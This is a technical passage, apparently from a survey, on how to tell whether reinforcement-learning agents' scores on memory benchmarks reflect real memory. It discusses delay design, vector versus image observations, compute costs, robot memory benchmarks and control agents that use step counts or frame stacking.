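POPGym's labyrinth results support the objection. On the hard version of Labyrinth Explore, the memoryless network scored 0.86 and the LSTM −0.21. On the easy version of Labyrinth Escape, the memoryless network and the GRU tied at 0.96. The main exception was the medium version of Escape, where the GRU averaged 0.23 and the memoryless network −0.09, but the GRU's three runs differed widely. The memoryless network's lead on the hard version of Escape is also uncertain, because the network's average of −0.25 and standard deviation of 0.95 would fit one run that learned to escape and two that failed.

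These scores show that the labyrinths can be explored well without memory, but not that memory is useless there. An LSTM can also follow a wall without using its internal state, so its score of −0.21 means that it trained badly.

Memory Maze differs from the labyrinths because the agent has to return to places it has already been, and its score depends on how quickly it gets there. A wall-follower would still reach some targets, and one can estimate how many. Suppose the largest flat maze consists of nine 3 × 3 rooms joined by eight one-tile doorways, with no loops. Following the wall takes eight moves around each room, and two moves in each direction through each doorway:

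$$9 \times 8 + 8 \times 2 \times 2 = 104 \text{ moves per lap}.$$

The next target is half a lap away on average, or 52 moves, so a wall-following agent would reach about 77 targets in 4,000 moves, a quarter of the shortest-path score. DreamerV3's 46.2 and TWISTER's 72.0 are both lower, so they aren't evidence that the agents remembered the maze. R2I's 171.6 is more than twice the wall-following score, so wall-following is an unlikely explanation for it.

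A quarter of the shortest-path score in the 3D maze is about 22. IMPALA scored below this at 17.7 and only slightly above it at 27.7 after longer training, while R2I (42.0) and the person (67.7) scored well above it. The estimate is rough because real mazes can have loops and longer corridors, and an agent in 3D can spot a target from across a room. A trained memoryless agent would give a more reliable figure, but Pasukonis and colleagues included one only in the probe tests.

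Another piece of evidence is that the person collected rewards slowly at first and faster once they knew the maze, whereas a wall-follower would collect them at a steady rate. Gupta and colleagues more directly tested the value of returning, using simulated houses where an agent has to find one household object after another. A transformer that couldn't look back at its earlier searches did much worse than one that could. Both received their position and direction from a sensor, so the difference came from remembering the house and its contents.

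## How the delay is set and what that changes

In Memory Maze, the time between seeing an object and needing to find it again depends on the layout, the order of the targets and how fast the agent moves. Designers of other benchmarks often control this delay more tightly, and how they set it affects what an agent learns and what its score means.

| How the delay works | Example | Length of the delay |
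|---|---|---|
| The same in every episode | Repeat Previous | 4, 32 or 64 steps, depending on the version |
| One of a few values | Ballet | Pauses of 16 or 48 steps between dances |
| Random within a range | Minigrid Memory, Random versions | Varies with the hallway |
| Depends on the agent's actions | Mystery Path, Concentration | Until the agent gets back to a tile, or turns up a matching card |
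| Filled with other tasks | Word learning | 0 to 2 distractor tasks in training, 10 or 20 in testing |
| Grows as the agent succeeds | Endless Mortar Mayhem | Each round is 24 steps longer than the last |

### Predictable and unpredictable delays

If the delay never changes, a network can retrieve a cue by how many steps ago it appeared. This is why the LRU could master the medium version of Repeat Previous, where the delay is fixed, but not Repeat First, where the delay grows with every step.

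Lampinen and colleagues note that an agent in Ballet can't rely on recalling something after a fixed time, because both the pauses and the number of dances vary between episodes. The delay also depends on where the named dance came in the sequence. In the longest ballet, the instruction may name a dance that has just finished or one that finished 448 steps earlier.

MiniHack offers Memento's short and long corridors as separate tasks, so each gets its own score. This makes the results easy to read, but an agent trained on only one version gets no practice with other delays.

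In Mystery Path, an agent that falls has to remember where it fell until it has retraced its steps, so a slower agent has to remember for longer. The endless version allows up to 20 steps per tile, so an agent that falls after 26 tiles, the GRU's average, could take as many as 520 steps to get back. In Concentration, the delay depends on which cards the agent chooses to turn over. Two agents may face different delays in these games, so their scores don't measure memory under equal conditions.

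Similarly, in endless games such as Endless Mortar Mayhem, an agent reaches the later rounds only by succeeding in the earlier ones, so an agent that keeps failing early gets almost no practice with long delays.

### Ten commands, ten different delays

The finite version of Mortar Mayhem has a fixed timetable, but the agent has to remember some commands for much longer than others. According to the default settings that Pleines and colleagues published, each command appears for three steps and a one-step pause follows. After all ten commands, the agent has 18 steps to reach the first tile and must stay there for six more. It then does the same for each of the other commands. The longest possible episode is

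$$10 \times (3 + 1) + 10 \times (18 + 6) - 2 = 278 \text{ steps}.$$

Showing the whole list takes 40 steps. Command $i$ appears after $4(i-1)$ steps, and its turn begins after $40 + 24(i-1)$ steps, so the delay is

$$d_i = 40 + 24(i-1) - 4(i-1) = 40 + 20(i-1).$$

The first command is due 40 steps after it appears, the sixth after 140 and the tenth after 220. The delay grows because carrying out a command takes six times as long as showing one.

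This makes a middling score hard to interpret. The GRU's best run completed 6.2 commands on average, so it typically failed at about the seventh, which is due 160 steps after it is shown. The GRU may have been unable to store more than six commands, or unable to remember any command for that long. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by lengthening the pause between commands from 1 step to 21. Showing a command would then take as long as carrying it out, so each would be due 240 steps after it was shown.

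The environment samples each duration from a list in its settings, so researchers can vary the timing by adding values to the lists. By default, each list contains only one value, so every episode follows the same timetable and the agent can tell which command is due from the elapsed time alone.

### Fixed and random hallways

Minigrid Memory comes in fixed versions, where the hallway always has the same length for a given maze size, and Random versions, where the length varies. The Farama Foundation's description lists both but doesn't give the rule for choosing a random length.

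In October 2026, Shchendrigin and colleagues trained an LSTM agent and ALER, their agent with memory slots, on both kinds of hallway. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Maze | LSTM, fixed | LSTM, random | ALER, fixed | ALER, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 11 × 11 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 13 × 13 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
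| 17 × 17 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Both agents did better with random hallways in every size of maze, even though the delay was unpredictable. The fixed hallway runs nearly the full width of the maze, so the random ones are presumably no longer and usually shorter.

An average over mixed lengths can conceal complete failure in the longest hallways. Suppose an agent remembers the cue in a share $s$ of the episodes and guesses in the rest. Its success rate is

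$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}.$$

The LSTM's score of 0.72 in the largest maze corresponds to $s = 0.44$. It could have reached that score by mastering the shortest 44% of hallways and guessing in the rest, including the longest. In the fixed version, it was also nearly guessing.

ALER's improvement is harder to explain this way. Its 0.98 corresponds to $s = 0.96$, which leaves only 4% of episodes for guessing. If there are about ten equally likely lengths and the fixed length is one of them, the longest hallway makes up about 10% of episodes. ALER must then have done better than guessing there, even though it learned nothing useful when trained on that hallway alone. The evidence is indirect because each run had only 100 test episodes, few of which would have used the longest hallway.

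### Short hallways as a curriculum

The most likely explanation for ALER's result is that short hallways act as a built-in curriculum. In a short hallway, few steps separate the cue from the reward, so the network can more easily learn that the first object matters. It can then apply this to longer hallways. Pleines and colleagues describe endless games as an automatic curriculum for a similar reason.

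In short hallways, the agent may learn to find the cue rather than to remember it for longer, much as agents did with the exploration bonus in Malegaonkar and colleagues' experiments. A wandering agent is more likely to come across the cue and the fork in quick succession when the hallway is short.

Some runs can also learn the task in fixed hallways. ALER's average of 0.83 in the fixed 13 × 13 maze, with a reported spread of 0.23, would fit two runs that learned the task almost perfectly and one that only guessed. Varying the hallways may therefore help mainly by making a run more likely to start learning.

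Varying the delay doesn't always help. In the maze with runes, the LSTM did much worse on the combination of NoOp and Invert when the hallway's length was random. The differentiable neural computer, one of the designs in the POPGym comparison, had an even larger drop in Endless T-Maze. It succeeded every time in a single corridor of 5 or 10 steps, but never when the length was random. Guessing at the junction would have succeeded about half the time, so the network must have failed at more than remembering the sign.

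Researchers could test the curriculum explanation by training one group of agents on hallways of random length and another on the longest hallway alone, then testing both only on the longest. Shchendrigin and colleagues average their random-hallway scores over all lengths, so those scores can't be used for this comparison.

### Hidden objects and 30-second pauses

Lampinen and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in 2021 with a test of object permanence, the knowledge that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The agent stands in a 3D room facing three boxes. One at a time, an object jumps out of each box and back in three times, and a pause may follow. After the last pause, the lids close and the agent must turn until it can't see the boxes, which earns a reward of 0.3. It then receives an instruction such as "go to the box containing the duck" and earns 1 for choosing correctly.

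The pauses last 0, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Some agents trained on all four lengths, and others trained only on 30-second pauses. The table gives average success rates over three runs for HCAM, the memory that divides the past into chunks, and for two other designs. Guessing succeeds 33% of the time.

| Pause in the test | Pauses in training | HCAM | Gated Transformer-XL | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
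| None | 0 to 30 seconds | 96.7% | 82.2% | 33.2% |
| 30 seconds | 0 to 30 seconds | 91.7% | 46.1% | 34.8% |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds only | 82.9% | 31.1% | – |

HCAM learned the long version without training on any short episodes, so a curriculum isn't always necessary. Its average was about nine points lower than with mixed training, but the three runs varied too much for this to be good evidence that the short episodes helped.

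The transformer may have benefited from training on mixed pauses. It did no better than guessing with only long pauses, but averaged 46.1% with mixed ones. However, the standard deviation was 20 points, which could mean that one run reached about 69% and the other two guessed. The LSTM failed even without pauses, so we can't use its results to judge the effect of longer ones.

Differences in training may explain the contrast with ALER. As in Ballet, all the agents in the object task also learned to reconstruct what they had just observed. ALER learned from rewards alone, so episodes in which the reward came soon after the cue could help it more.

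As in Mortar Mayhem, the delay varies within an episode. A pause follows each object, so with 30-second pauses the agent must remember the first object for at least 90 seconds but the last for only a little over 30. An agent that remembered only the last object could choose at random between the other two boxes when asked about anything else. It would succeed

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

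of the time. Separate scores for the first, second and third objects would show whether an agent had done this.

### New words and distractor tasks

The object task tests agents on delays they practised in training. Lampinen and colleagues' word-learning task also tests whether agents can remember for longer than training required.

In each episode, the agent learns new names for three objects in a 3D room. It then goes through several distractor tasks before it has to lift one of the three objects by name. In each distractor task, the agent must lift one of three other objects, whose names never change. It earns a reward of 0.1 for lifting the right one. If it picks a wrong one, it has to keep trying until it succeeds or 20 seconds have passed, so mistakes lengthen the delay before the final test.

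The agents trained on episodes with zero, one or two distractor tasks. HCAM and the transformer both learned these episodes well, so their training scores barely differ. The differences appeared when Lampinen and colleagues tested the agents with ten distractors. The researchers also joined several episodes together and, at the end, asked for a word from the first. During training, the agents had never needed to recall a word from an earlier episode.

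| Test | HCAM | Gated Transformer-XL | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 distractors | 93.0% | 76.7% | 21.0% |
| 4 episodes, no distractors | 82.8% | 49.3% | 19.8% |
| 2 episodes, 5 distractors in each | 71.1% | 48.7% | 22.9% |

Guessing among the three objects at the end would succeed 33% of the time. The LSTM scored lower because it often ran out of time before the final choice, and an unfinished episode counts as a failure. A delay full of tasks therefore tests whether the agent can complete the tasks as well as whether it can remember. Adding distractors also lengthens the delay, so these results don't show whether the extra time or the extra activity caused the transformer's errors.

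A longer delay gives HCAM more chunks to search, but it doesn't erase anything. In 93 successful tests across four episodes, Lampinen and colleagues found that all four layers of the memory gave more weight to the first learning phase when the question was about a word from that phase. An LSTM instead has to keep later events from overwriting the names in its state.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried 20 distractors, ten times as many as in the longest training episodes. HCAM still did better than guessing, but its original success was partly due to the overlong attention window that also affected some of the Ballet experiments. With the window corrected, HCAM generalized less well, so the researchers moved the 20-distractor test to an appendix and used the slightly easier tests in the table for their main results.

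Making the transformer twice as wide or twice as deep didn't close the gap. In a search over training settings, one version did somewhat better than guessing on one of the harder tests, but three new runs with the same settings didn't repeat the result.

### Storing a cue in a form that doesn't depend on its age

An agent can do well at the delays it was trained on but fail at slightly longer ones. The LSTM agent did so in Endless T-Maze, while ALER handled corridors three times as long as those in its training.

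To find out why, Shchendrigin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current cue from ALER's recurrent state at the junctions of 20-step corridors, then applied the same classifier to 50-step corridors. It was still right about 95% of the time, so the network must store the current cue in nearly the same form however long ago it appeared. An agent needs this consistency to cope with unfamiliar delays, and the LRU lacks it.

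The result was different for the previous corridor's cue, which the agent no longer needed. The classifier trained on 20-step corridors did little better than guessing on 50-step ones, but a new classifier trained on the longer corridors was right 98% of the time. The agent still encoded the old cue, but in a form that depended on the length of the corridors.

The agents in this experiment had trained on corridors of 2 to 10 steps. With 20 corridors of 50 steps, they succeeded 72% of the time. An agent has to make all 20 turns correctly to succeed, so if mistakes are independent, it must get each turn right 98.4% of the time.

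However, Shchendrigin and colleagues saved several versions of each agent during training and tested the one that did best on 20 corridors of 20 steps. The agents never trained on corridors that long, but because the researchers used them to choose a version, the 50-step corridors are a cleaner test of unfamiliar delays.

### Reporting delays along with scores

Researchers should state which delays the agent trained on and how often each occurred, which delays they used to choose between saved versions of the agent, and which they used in the final test. Describing the hallways only as "random" isn't enough, because two experimenters could draw the lengths from different ranges.

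They should also report the score at each delay, alongside the score expected from guessing. An average success rate of 0.75 in Minigrid Memory could come from an agent that is right three-quarters of the time at every hallway length, or from one that never fails in the shorter half of the hallways and guesses in the rest. The first agent's errors may have nothing to do with delay, while the second agent can't handle delays beyond a certain length.

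When the agent's own behaviour affects the delay, the experimenter can record how many steps have passed since the agent last observed the relevant cue and group decisions by that number. In Mystery Path, this would mean comparing agents' decisions when the relevant falls happened equally long ago. In an endless game, the experimenter would also report how many training episodes reached each round, because an agent that fails in round six may have had very little practice there.

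## Vector or visual observations

An agent can fail after a long delay because it forgot the cue or because it never recognised it. Recognition is rarely a problem when the observation is a vector. If the cue is a red key, two numbers can stand for "key" and "red", and the agent only has to remember them. An 84 × 84 pixel colour image contains 21,168 numbers, and the network must learn which of them belong to the key before it can store anything useful.

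In 2023 Morad and colleagues argued for vector observations, mainly because images make training slower. They noted that learning from pixels takes about ten times as long as learning from a vector, and that partially observable tasks often take ten times as long as fully observable ones. Agents in popular 3D benchmarks had needed hundreds of billions of steps, or several weeks on a graphics card. Few researchers can repeat experiments on that scale, so they advised giving up pixels until agents could learn from less experience.

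Images are closer than vectors to what an agent would face in real use. A robot that has to put a mug back after cleaning must recognise the mug, notice where it stood and remember that position rather than thousands of irrelevant details. In a vector task, the designer has already done much of this selection by deciding which numbers to include. POPGym's agents receive a card's suit as a number, so a good score doesn't show that they could find the card on a cluttered table.

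Vector observations are the better choice for comparing memory designs, because requiring every network to learn to process images first adds little to the comparison. But a researcher who wants to know whether an agent would work on a real robot needs to include that step.

### What each kind of experiment costs

Most of the computation in an experiment goes into simulating the game and into running and training the network that plays it. Memory Gym simulates its games on the CPU. *POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) simulates image-based tasks on the same GPU that trains the network, which avoids copying every image from the CPU. It prepares card images and tile positions in advance, so drawing a new scene mostly means combining stored pieces.

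| Benchmark | Observation | Simulation speed | One training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym | A few numbers | 20,000 to 469,000 steps per second on a 2020 MacBook Air | Often under 2 hours on a consumer graphics card |
| Memory Gym | 84 × 84 image | 5,800 to 14,000 steps per second on a Ryzen 7 2700X processor | Endless Mortar Mayhem: 57 hours (GRU) or 77 hours (Transformer-XL) on an A100, a data-centre graphics card |
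| POPGym Arcade | 128 × 128 image | About 100 times as fast as POPGym, using an RTX 4090 graphics card | About 2.3 hours on average on an RTX 4090 |

POPGym Arcade reaches this speed even though its observations are about 10,000 times larger than POPGym's. Its speed grows in proportion to the number of games running at once, up to 128. Beyond that, the graphics card starts to run out of capacity, and adding games helps less.

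Simulation is usually a small part of a training run. Most of the POPGym runs lasted 15 million steps, which a MacBook Air can simulate in 30 seconds to 12 minutes, depending on the task. But on the slower processor of Google's free Colab service, Labyrinth Explore ran at only 1,374 steps per second, so the same number of steps would take about three hours.

The GRU agent trained for about 820 million steps in Endless Mortar Mayhem. At the measured speed of 9,330 steps per second, one processor core would need about 24 hours to simulate them, and 32 cores sharing the work equally would need about 46 minutes. The run took 57 hours on a 32-core machine, so nearly all the time must have gone to something other than simulation. Pleines and colleagues attribute most of the training time to running the network, which has to process each image and choose an action before the game can advance.

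Simulation adds more to the run time when the game restarts often. In Mystery Path, a run with the plain version of Transformer-XL took 51 hours, while one with the gated version took only 46, even though the gated network requires more computation. The plain version had learned to play better, so it finished its episodes sooner and the game had to build new levels more often.

Training on vector observations can also be slow. In the 1,500-step Passive T-Maze, where each observation is a short vector, Ni and colleagues needed about six days on an A100 to train a transformer and four to train an LSTM. Their training time grows with the number of episodes multiplied by the square of the episode length. By that rule, the transformer should have taken a little over three days on their 1,000-step image task, Passive Visual Match, but it took about five. The images, the different training algorithm,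 or both may explain the difference. In both tasks, the long episodes accounted for much of the training time.

The longer a run takes, the fewer times researchers can repeat it. Pleines and colleagues had 25,000 hours of GPU time for their whole project, enough for about 325 Transformer-XL runs in Endless Mortar Mayhem, and they ran each main experiment five times. Even if each of the 1,755 POPGym runs had taken two hours, the total would have been only 3,510 hours.

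POPGym Arcade weakens the speed argument for vectors. Wang and colleagues trained just over 1,000 agents, nearly all of them on images, in about 2,350 hours. Steven Morad, who led the 2023 paper that advised against pixels, also co-wrote POPGym Arcade. Even with faster simulation, a low score on images is hard to interpret, because the agent may have failed to recognise what it saw rather than to remember it.

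### Minigrid as symbols and as pixels

Minigrid lies between these extremes. Its default observation is a block of 7 × 7 tiles with three numbers each, or 147 numbers. The numbers are codes, so a key always produces the same value for "key". The library can also draw the same view as an image. Shchendrigin and colleagues used 56 × 56 pixel images for their rune mazes, so each tile took up 8 × 8 pixels and the observation grew to 9,408 numbers.

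A network that receives the codes still has to find the object among the walls and learn that it matters. The images are simple compared with a camera's, since a key looks much the same wherever it appears. Morad and colleagues say Minigrid is popular in memory research because agents learn much faster from the smaller observations of grid worlds than from those of 3D worlds.

With the two formats, a researcher can train one agent on codes and another on images, keeping the maze, actions, reward and memory network the same. Only the layers that process the observation need to differ, so a gap between the scores would show how much harder the images make the task. Miniworld, a related library, presents similar tasks as first-person 3D scenes. Moving from Minigrid to Miniworld also changes how much of the scene the agent can see, so the cause of a gap is harder to identify.

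### Passive Visual Match

Ni and colleagues came close to such an experiment by training LSTMs and transformers on a vector task and an image task with a similar structure. The vector task was the Passive T-Maze, which the transformer solved at every length up to 1,500 steps. The image task, Passive Visual Match, has three phases:

- The agent sees a coloured square, which is the cue.
- It spends the delay in an area with apples, each of which earns an immediate reward.
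- It sees three coloured squares and earns a final bonus for going to the one that matches the cue.

The agent sees only the 5 × 5 tiles around it, and an agent that guesses at the end succeeds a third of the time. Ni and colleagues tested delays that required 60 to 1,000 steps of memory. Above 120 steps, the transformer succeeded slightly more often than the LSTM, but both stayed close to one third. The LSTM's average at 1,000 steps excludes about 30% of its runs, which failed because of numerical errors.

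The apples may help explain why the transformer succeeds with a vector after 1,500 steps but fails with a colour in an image after 200, so these results don't establish that it can't remember the colour for that long. Suppose the final bonus is worth ten apples and the agent can collect one apple every ten steps. After a 100-step delay, the bonus makes up half the total reward. After 1,000 steps it makes up only 9%, and because guessing wins the bonus a third of the time, remembering the colour adds only 6% of the total. Most of what the network learns from reward is then how to collect apples.

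The results fit this explanation. On the long versions, the transformer and the LSTM had nearly the same success rate, but the transformer earned a much higher total reward because it collected more apples. Someone who looked only at total reward would think the transformer had better long-term memory.

The two tasks differ in other ways too. In the T-maze, the agent immediately loses reward for any wrong move in the corridor, and it trained with an algorithm whose random moves became very rare. Passive Visual Match has three possible answers instead of two, and the agent trained with a different algorithm that rewards varied actions. Success with vectors therefore may not carry over to a more complicated image task, but this comparison can't show how much of the drop the images caused. Researchers could measure that by drawing the T-maze as images, or by replacing the images in Passive Visual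 Match with tile codes, and keeping everything else the same.

### Learning to see by reconstructing the image

A late reward provides very little information about how a network should encode what it saw early on. In the largest Ballet task, an untrained agent picks the right dancer one time in eight by luck. These successes have no consistent connection with how it encoded the dances, so the reward doesn't yet indicate which details to keep. The memory can't learn to store a dance until the image-processing layers can distinguish one dance from another, and those layers get little useful feedback until the memory retains the dance until the end of the episode.

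Observation reconstruction gives the network something to learn at every step. An extra set of layers takes the network's output and tries to redraw the image that the agent has just received. If a colour value in the image is $p$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network predicts $\hat p$, the error for that value is

$$L_R = -\big[\,p \log \hat p + (1-p)\log(1-\hat p)\,\big].$$

For a fully bright value, $p = 1$, a prediction of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and a prediction of 0.9 gives 0.11. The network can reduce this error only if its output contains enough detail to redraw the image, and it gets this feedback even in episodes without reward.

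Pleines and colleagues multiply the error by 0.1 and add it to the usual PPO training objective. They attach the drawing layers after the memory, so the details have to pass through it. Attaching the drawing layers directly to the image-processing layers gave "catastrophic" results. The extra computation added about three hours to a 77-hour run.

HCAM in Ballet and Transformer-XL in Mortar Mayhem both relied on reconstructing observations. Gradients don't flow back into their stored steps, so the image-processing layers have to encode each observation usefully the first time, and reconstruction trains them to do this. The GRU did about as well without reconstruction on the finite games, but reconstruction helped it learn Searing Spotlights with less training, probably because the coin and exit are seldom visible there.

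An obvious weakness of the method is that it treats every pixel as equally important. A network can reduce most of its error by reproducing the floor and walls well, even if it blurs a small cue. It also learns to describe the present image, but the error does not depend on whether it keeps that description for later.

An agent can fail with images for reasons other than poor vision. Pleines and colleagues tested a version of Searing Spotlights in which everything stayed visible, using the training settings from their earlier work. The GRU agent succeeded 43% of the time, and 39% with reconstruction added. When they turned off a step that rescales PPO's estimates of how much better each action was than expected, the agent succeeded every time.

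### Robot arms

In robot manipulation tasks, the agent has to control an arm as well as interpret images. MIKASA-Robo, the robotic part of Cherepanov and colleagues' suite, has 32 tasks in 12 groups. In ShellGame, the robot sees a ball for five steps, then three mugs appear, one of them covering the ball, and the robot has to touch, push or lift that mug. In other tasks it has to catch a rolling ball, or move a cube and later return it to where it started.

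The episodes are short, at most 180 steps, and the designers used plain shapes on uncluttered tables so that the tasks would mainly test memory. Even so, each observation normally includes two 128 × 128 colour images, one from above and one from the gripper, which together contain 98,304 numbers. The agent also receives the robot's joint positions.

A memoryless agent can solve all 32 tasks, not just the colour ones, when it receives the full state of the simulation as a vector. That vector includes the answer, such as which mug hides the ball, so the drop in score when the agent receives images instead reflects the difficulty of both seeing and remembering.

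Researchers could separate failures of memory from failures of vision or control, since the suite lets them combine inputs. An agent that receives the images together with the answer has to see and control the arm but doesn't need memory. If that agent also fails, forgetting can't be the main problem. This test would be useful for the colour tasks, where the LSTM agent's success rate fell to almost zero with five colours. When Cherepanov and colleagues rewarded only complete success, the agent failed even with three.

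Large pretrained robot models have similar trouble. OpenVLA turns images and a written instruction into arm movements. With three colours, it was right 59% of the time when it planned eight actions at once, but only 21% when it planned four. Guessing would give 33%. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that a long plan can bypass the need for memory, because the robot commits to a movement while it can still see the cue. With nine colours, the eight-action version was right only 6% of the time.

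Robot memory benchmarks multiplied in 2026, and scores on them rose quickly. *AgentMem* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested one system on four of them and compared it with results published up to November. The table gives success rates, except for LIBERO-Mem, where it gives the share of subgoals completed.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Baseline from the benchmark's own paper | AgentMem | Highest score in the comparison |
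|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME | 16 | 44.5% | 70.1% | 92.1% (Embodied-Astra) |
| RMBench | 9 of 10 | 42.0% | 62.3% | 94.0% (SimpleMemVLA) |
| LIBERO-Mem | 10 | 14.8% | 77.1% | 85.1% (SmoLSTM) |
| RoboDojo, memory tasks | 6 | 12.1% | 30.3% | 98.9% (HexaShell) |

The scores in the last column come from different papers with different training methods, so they are a rough guide to progress, and readers can't use them to rank the agents' memories. No method in that column has results on all four benchmarks.

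Many of these agents learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. AgentMem even learns what to remember this way, from labels that mark which images to keep and which facts to write down. It therefore doesn't have to discover from a late reward what is worth storing, a problem that held back agents in Ballet and Mortar Mayhem. Embodied-Astra instead calls GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can already interpret images. High scores from such systems show that an agent can solve the tasks from camera images, but provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning could teach one to do so from scratch.

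These systems are also far larger than the agents in the game benchmarks. Memory Gym's Transformer-XL has 2.8 million parameters, while AgentMem's two networks have about 4 billion and about 3.3 billion. The larger network uses recent images and its stored memory to select what the robot should do next. The smaller one moves the arm, using only the current images, the robot's position and the larger network's command. The larger network takes about 0.8 seconds per decision on an A100, while Embodied-Astra takes about 18 seconds for each call to its external model.

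AgentMem stores both images and text in memory, and Hu and colleagues tested the value of each. On six tasks, the complete system succeeded 67% of the time. With only the text, which lists past subgoals and important facts, the success rate was 57%. With only the images it was 28%, not much better than the 24% without any long-term memory. The text resembles the compact record that a designer supplies in a vector task, except that the network has to generate it from its observations.

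A robot with a full memory can score almost as badly as one with none if the second network, which moves the arm, can't identify the object to reach for. The first network normally marks a point in the current image to show the second which object to grasp or where to put it. When Hu and colleagues trained a version that could send only words, success fell from 67% to 23%, even though the memory was complete. More detailed descriptions of the objects raised it to only 25%.

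Tests on a real robot show that some manipulation tasks need only a short memory. In one task, the robot had to swap two similar blocks using a spare position. A model given only the current images failed all 15 trials, while AgentMem and the same kind of model given the eight most recent frames both succeeded in all 15. In another task, a person tapped out a pattern on four marked points and the robot had to repeat it. AgentMem reproduced 15 of 16 patterns, and the eight-frame model reproduced none. All 16 patterns had appeared in training, so the robot had to remember which one it had just seen but didn't have to learn a new sequence of movements.

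## Checking that a score reflects memory

Researchers can check whether success at a task is evidence of long-term memory by training a limited agent on the same task, such as one with no memory, a few recent frames, or only a count of the steps so far, and seeing whether it fails. For example, a robot model with only the eight most recent frames swapped two blocks as reliably as AgentMem did, so success at that task isn't evidence of long-term memory.

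### A few frames, or just the time

Morad and colleagues included a memoryless network in POPGym partly to check that the other networks didn't score higher just because they had more weights. The memoryless network scored highest on most of the labyrinth tasks, where an agent can get around by following a wall.

Frame stacking can be used to estimate roughly how far back an agent must remember to do a task. Pleines and colleagues tried it on a version of Mystery Path in which the agent moves one tile at a time. When the image showed where the path began and ended, an agent given the last 16 frames learned an effective policy. The success rate was 42% with 4 frames and about 29% with no memory. When the start and end were hidden, only the GRU and Transformer-XL agents were effective. A high score on the easier version is therefore not evidence of a memory longer than about 16 steps.

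In POPGym, a memoryless network that also received the step number nearly solved the easy pole task. Morad and colleagues found this entirely unexpected, because the step number isn't enough to work out the hidden part of the pole's state, and they don't explain the result. The step number might help by letting the agent vary its pushes over time, since without it the agent has to respond to the same observation in the same way every time.

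Mortar Mayhem gives a clearer example. Pleines and colleagues made a simplified version that displays all ten commands throughout the episode, so the agent only has to know which one is due. If each command takes eight steps, as in the default settings for tile-by-tile movement, the command due at step $t$ (counting from 0) is number

$$\lfloor t/8 \rfloor + 1.$$

A memoryless agent that was given the step number completed 9.6 of 10 commands. The two frame-stacking agents completed about 4.7 and 7.3, and the memoryless agent without the step number was ineffective. A recurrent network that completed all ten might therefore only be counting steps. In the full game, where the commands disappear, knowing the step number was not enough.

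### Memory or a clock?

A clock can also help when events follow no timetable, if the reward depends on time. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) studied this in XLand-MiniGrid, a fast library of worlds similar to Minigrid's. The agent moves on a 7 × 7 grid, sees the 5 × 5 tiles in front of it, and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball, with a green key as a distractor. The reward for success at step $t$ is $1 - 0.9t/32$, so faster success gets a higher reward, as in Minigrid Memory.

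Reveron-Fonseca first trained 30 pairs of agents, each with one LSTM agent and one memoryless agent. The LSTM agents picked up the ball in 84.0% of test episodes and the memoryless agents in 58.9%. The LSTM agent did better in 29 pairs and tied in the other. The ball is often out of sight, so the LSTM's lead could come from remembering which parts of the grid it had already seen.

But the LSTM also had nearly four times as many weights, and it could count steps. To separate these advantages, Reveron-Fonseca trained more agents and tested them on 64 maps that none had seen before. The table gives averages over 10 or 20 training runs.

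| Agent | Receives the step number? | Success on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 95.0% |
| Memoryless, same size as the LSTM | Yes | 91.7% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | Yes | 91.5% |
| Memoryless, small | Yes | 90.7% |
| Four stacked frames | Yes | 74.2% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | No | 67.0% |
| Memoryless, same size as the LSTM | No | 65.1% |
| Memoryless, small | No | 61.9% |

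Erasing the LSTM's state lowered its score by 28 percentage points, but giving the erased network the step number restored 24 of them. The drop alone is therefore weak evidence that the LSTM remembered what it had seen. The LSTM scored only 3.3 points higher than a memoryless network of the same size that was given the step number. Reveron-Fonseca had decided in advance that a lead of at least 15 points would count as support for memory.

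The likely reason is that the reward shrinks so quickly. Picking up the ball at step 5 earns 0.86, and at step 30 it earns 0.16. During training, the network estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, and this estimate is used to evaluate the agent's actions. A network that can't track how many steps have passed gives the same estimate for the same view early and late in the episode, so its evaluations of actions are often wrong.

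The LSTM's internal state did contain the time. A simple regression on the state explained 84% of the variation in the step number, compared with 52% for an untrained LSTM, whose state also drifts as observations come in. However, Reveron-Fonseca didn't test a reward that doesn't depend on time, which would check the explanation more directly. The audit also covers only one task, one training algorithm and small networks.

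Counting steps requires memory, so the LSTM's score does depend on its memory, but the score is only weak evidence that the LSTM remembers the map. Even the last 3.3 points could come from tracking time more accurately.

The frame-stacking agent received the same inputs as the memoryless agents with a clock, plus three earlier views, yet it scored 17.5 points lower than the larger of them. It must have been harder to train, so if a frame-stacking control fails, that is only weak evidence that a task needs a longer memory.

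### Telling differences from luck

The audit also measured how far chance affects such comparisons. Let $y_{smr}$ be the result when the agent from training run $s$ plays map $m$ for the $r$-th time. Reveron-Fonseca splits it into

$$y_{smr} = \mu + a_s + b_m + (ab)_{sm} + e_{smr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is how good that run's agent is, $b_m$ is how easy the map is, and $(ab)_{sm}$ is how well that agent suits that map. The last term, $e_{smr}$, is luck, because the agent picks its actions partly at random. To estimate the terms separately, Reveron-Fonseca had every saved agent play every map three more times.

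Luck in the test episodes accounted for about a quarter of the variation between pairs in the LSTM's final lead. The rest came from differences between the trained agents, so further training runs help more than further test episodes. A run counted as having "acquired" the task if its success rate was at least 75% at two checks in a row. Luck accounted for 76% of the variation in this yes-or-no result, so here further test episodes help more. Replaying the same saved agents changed the result for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs.

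Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two designs, using the usual 5% significance level. If $V$ is the variance of the difference from one pair of runs to the next, the number of pairs needed is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}.$$

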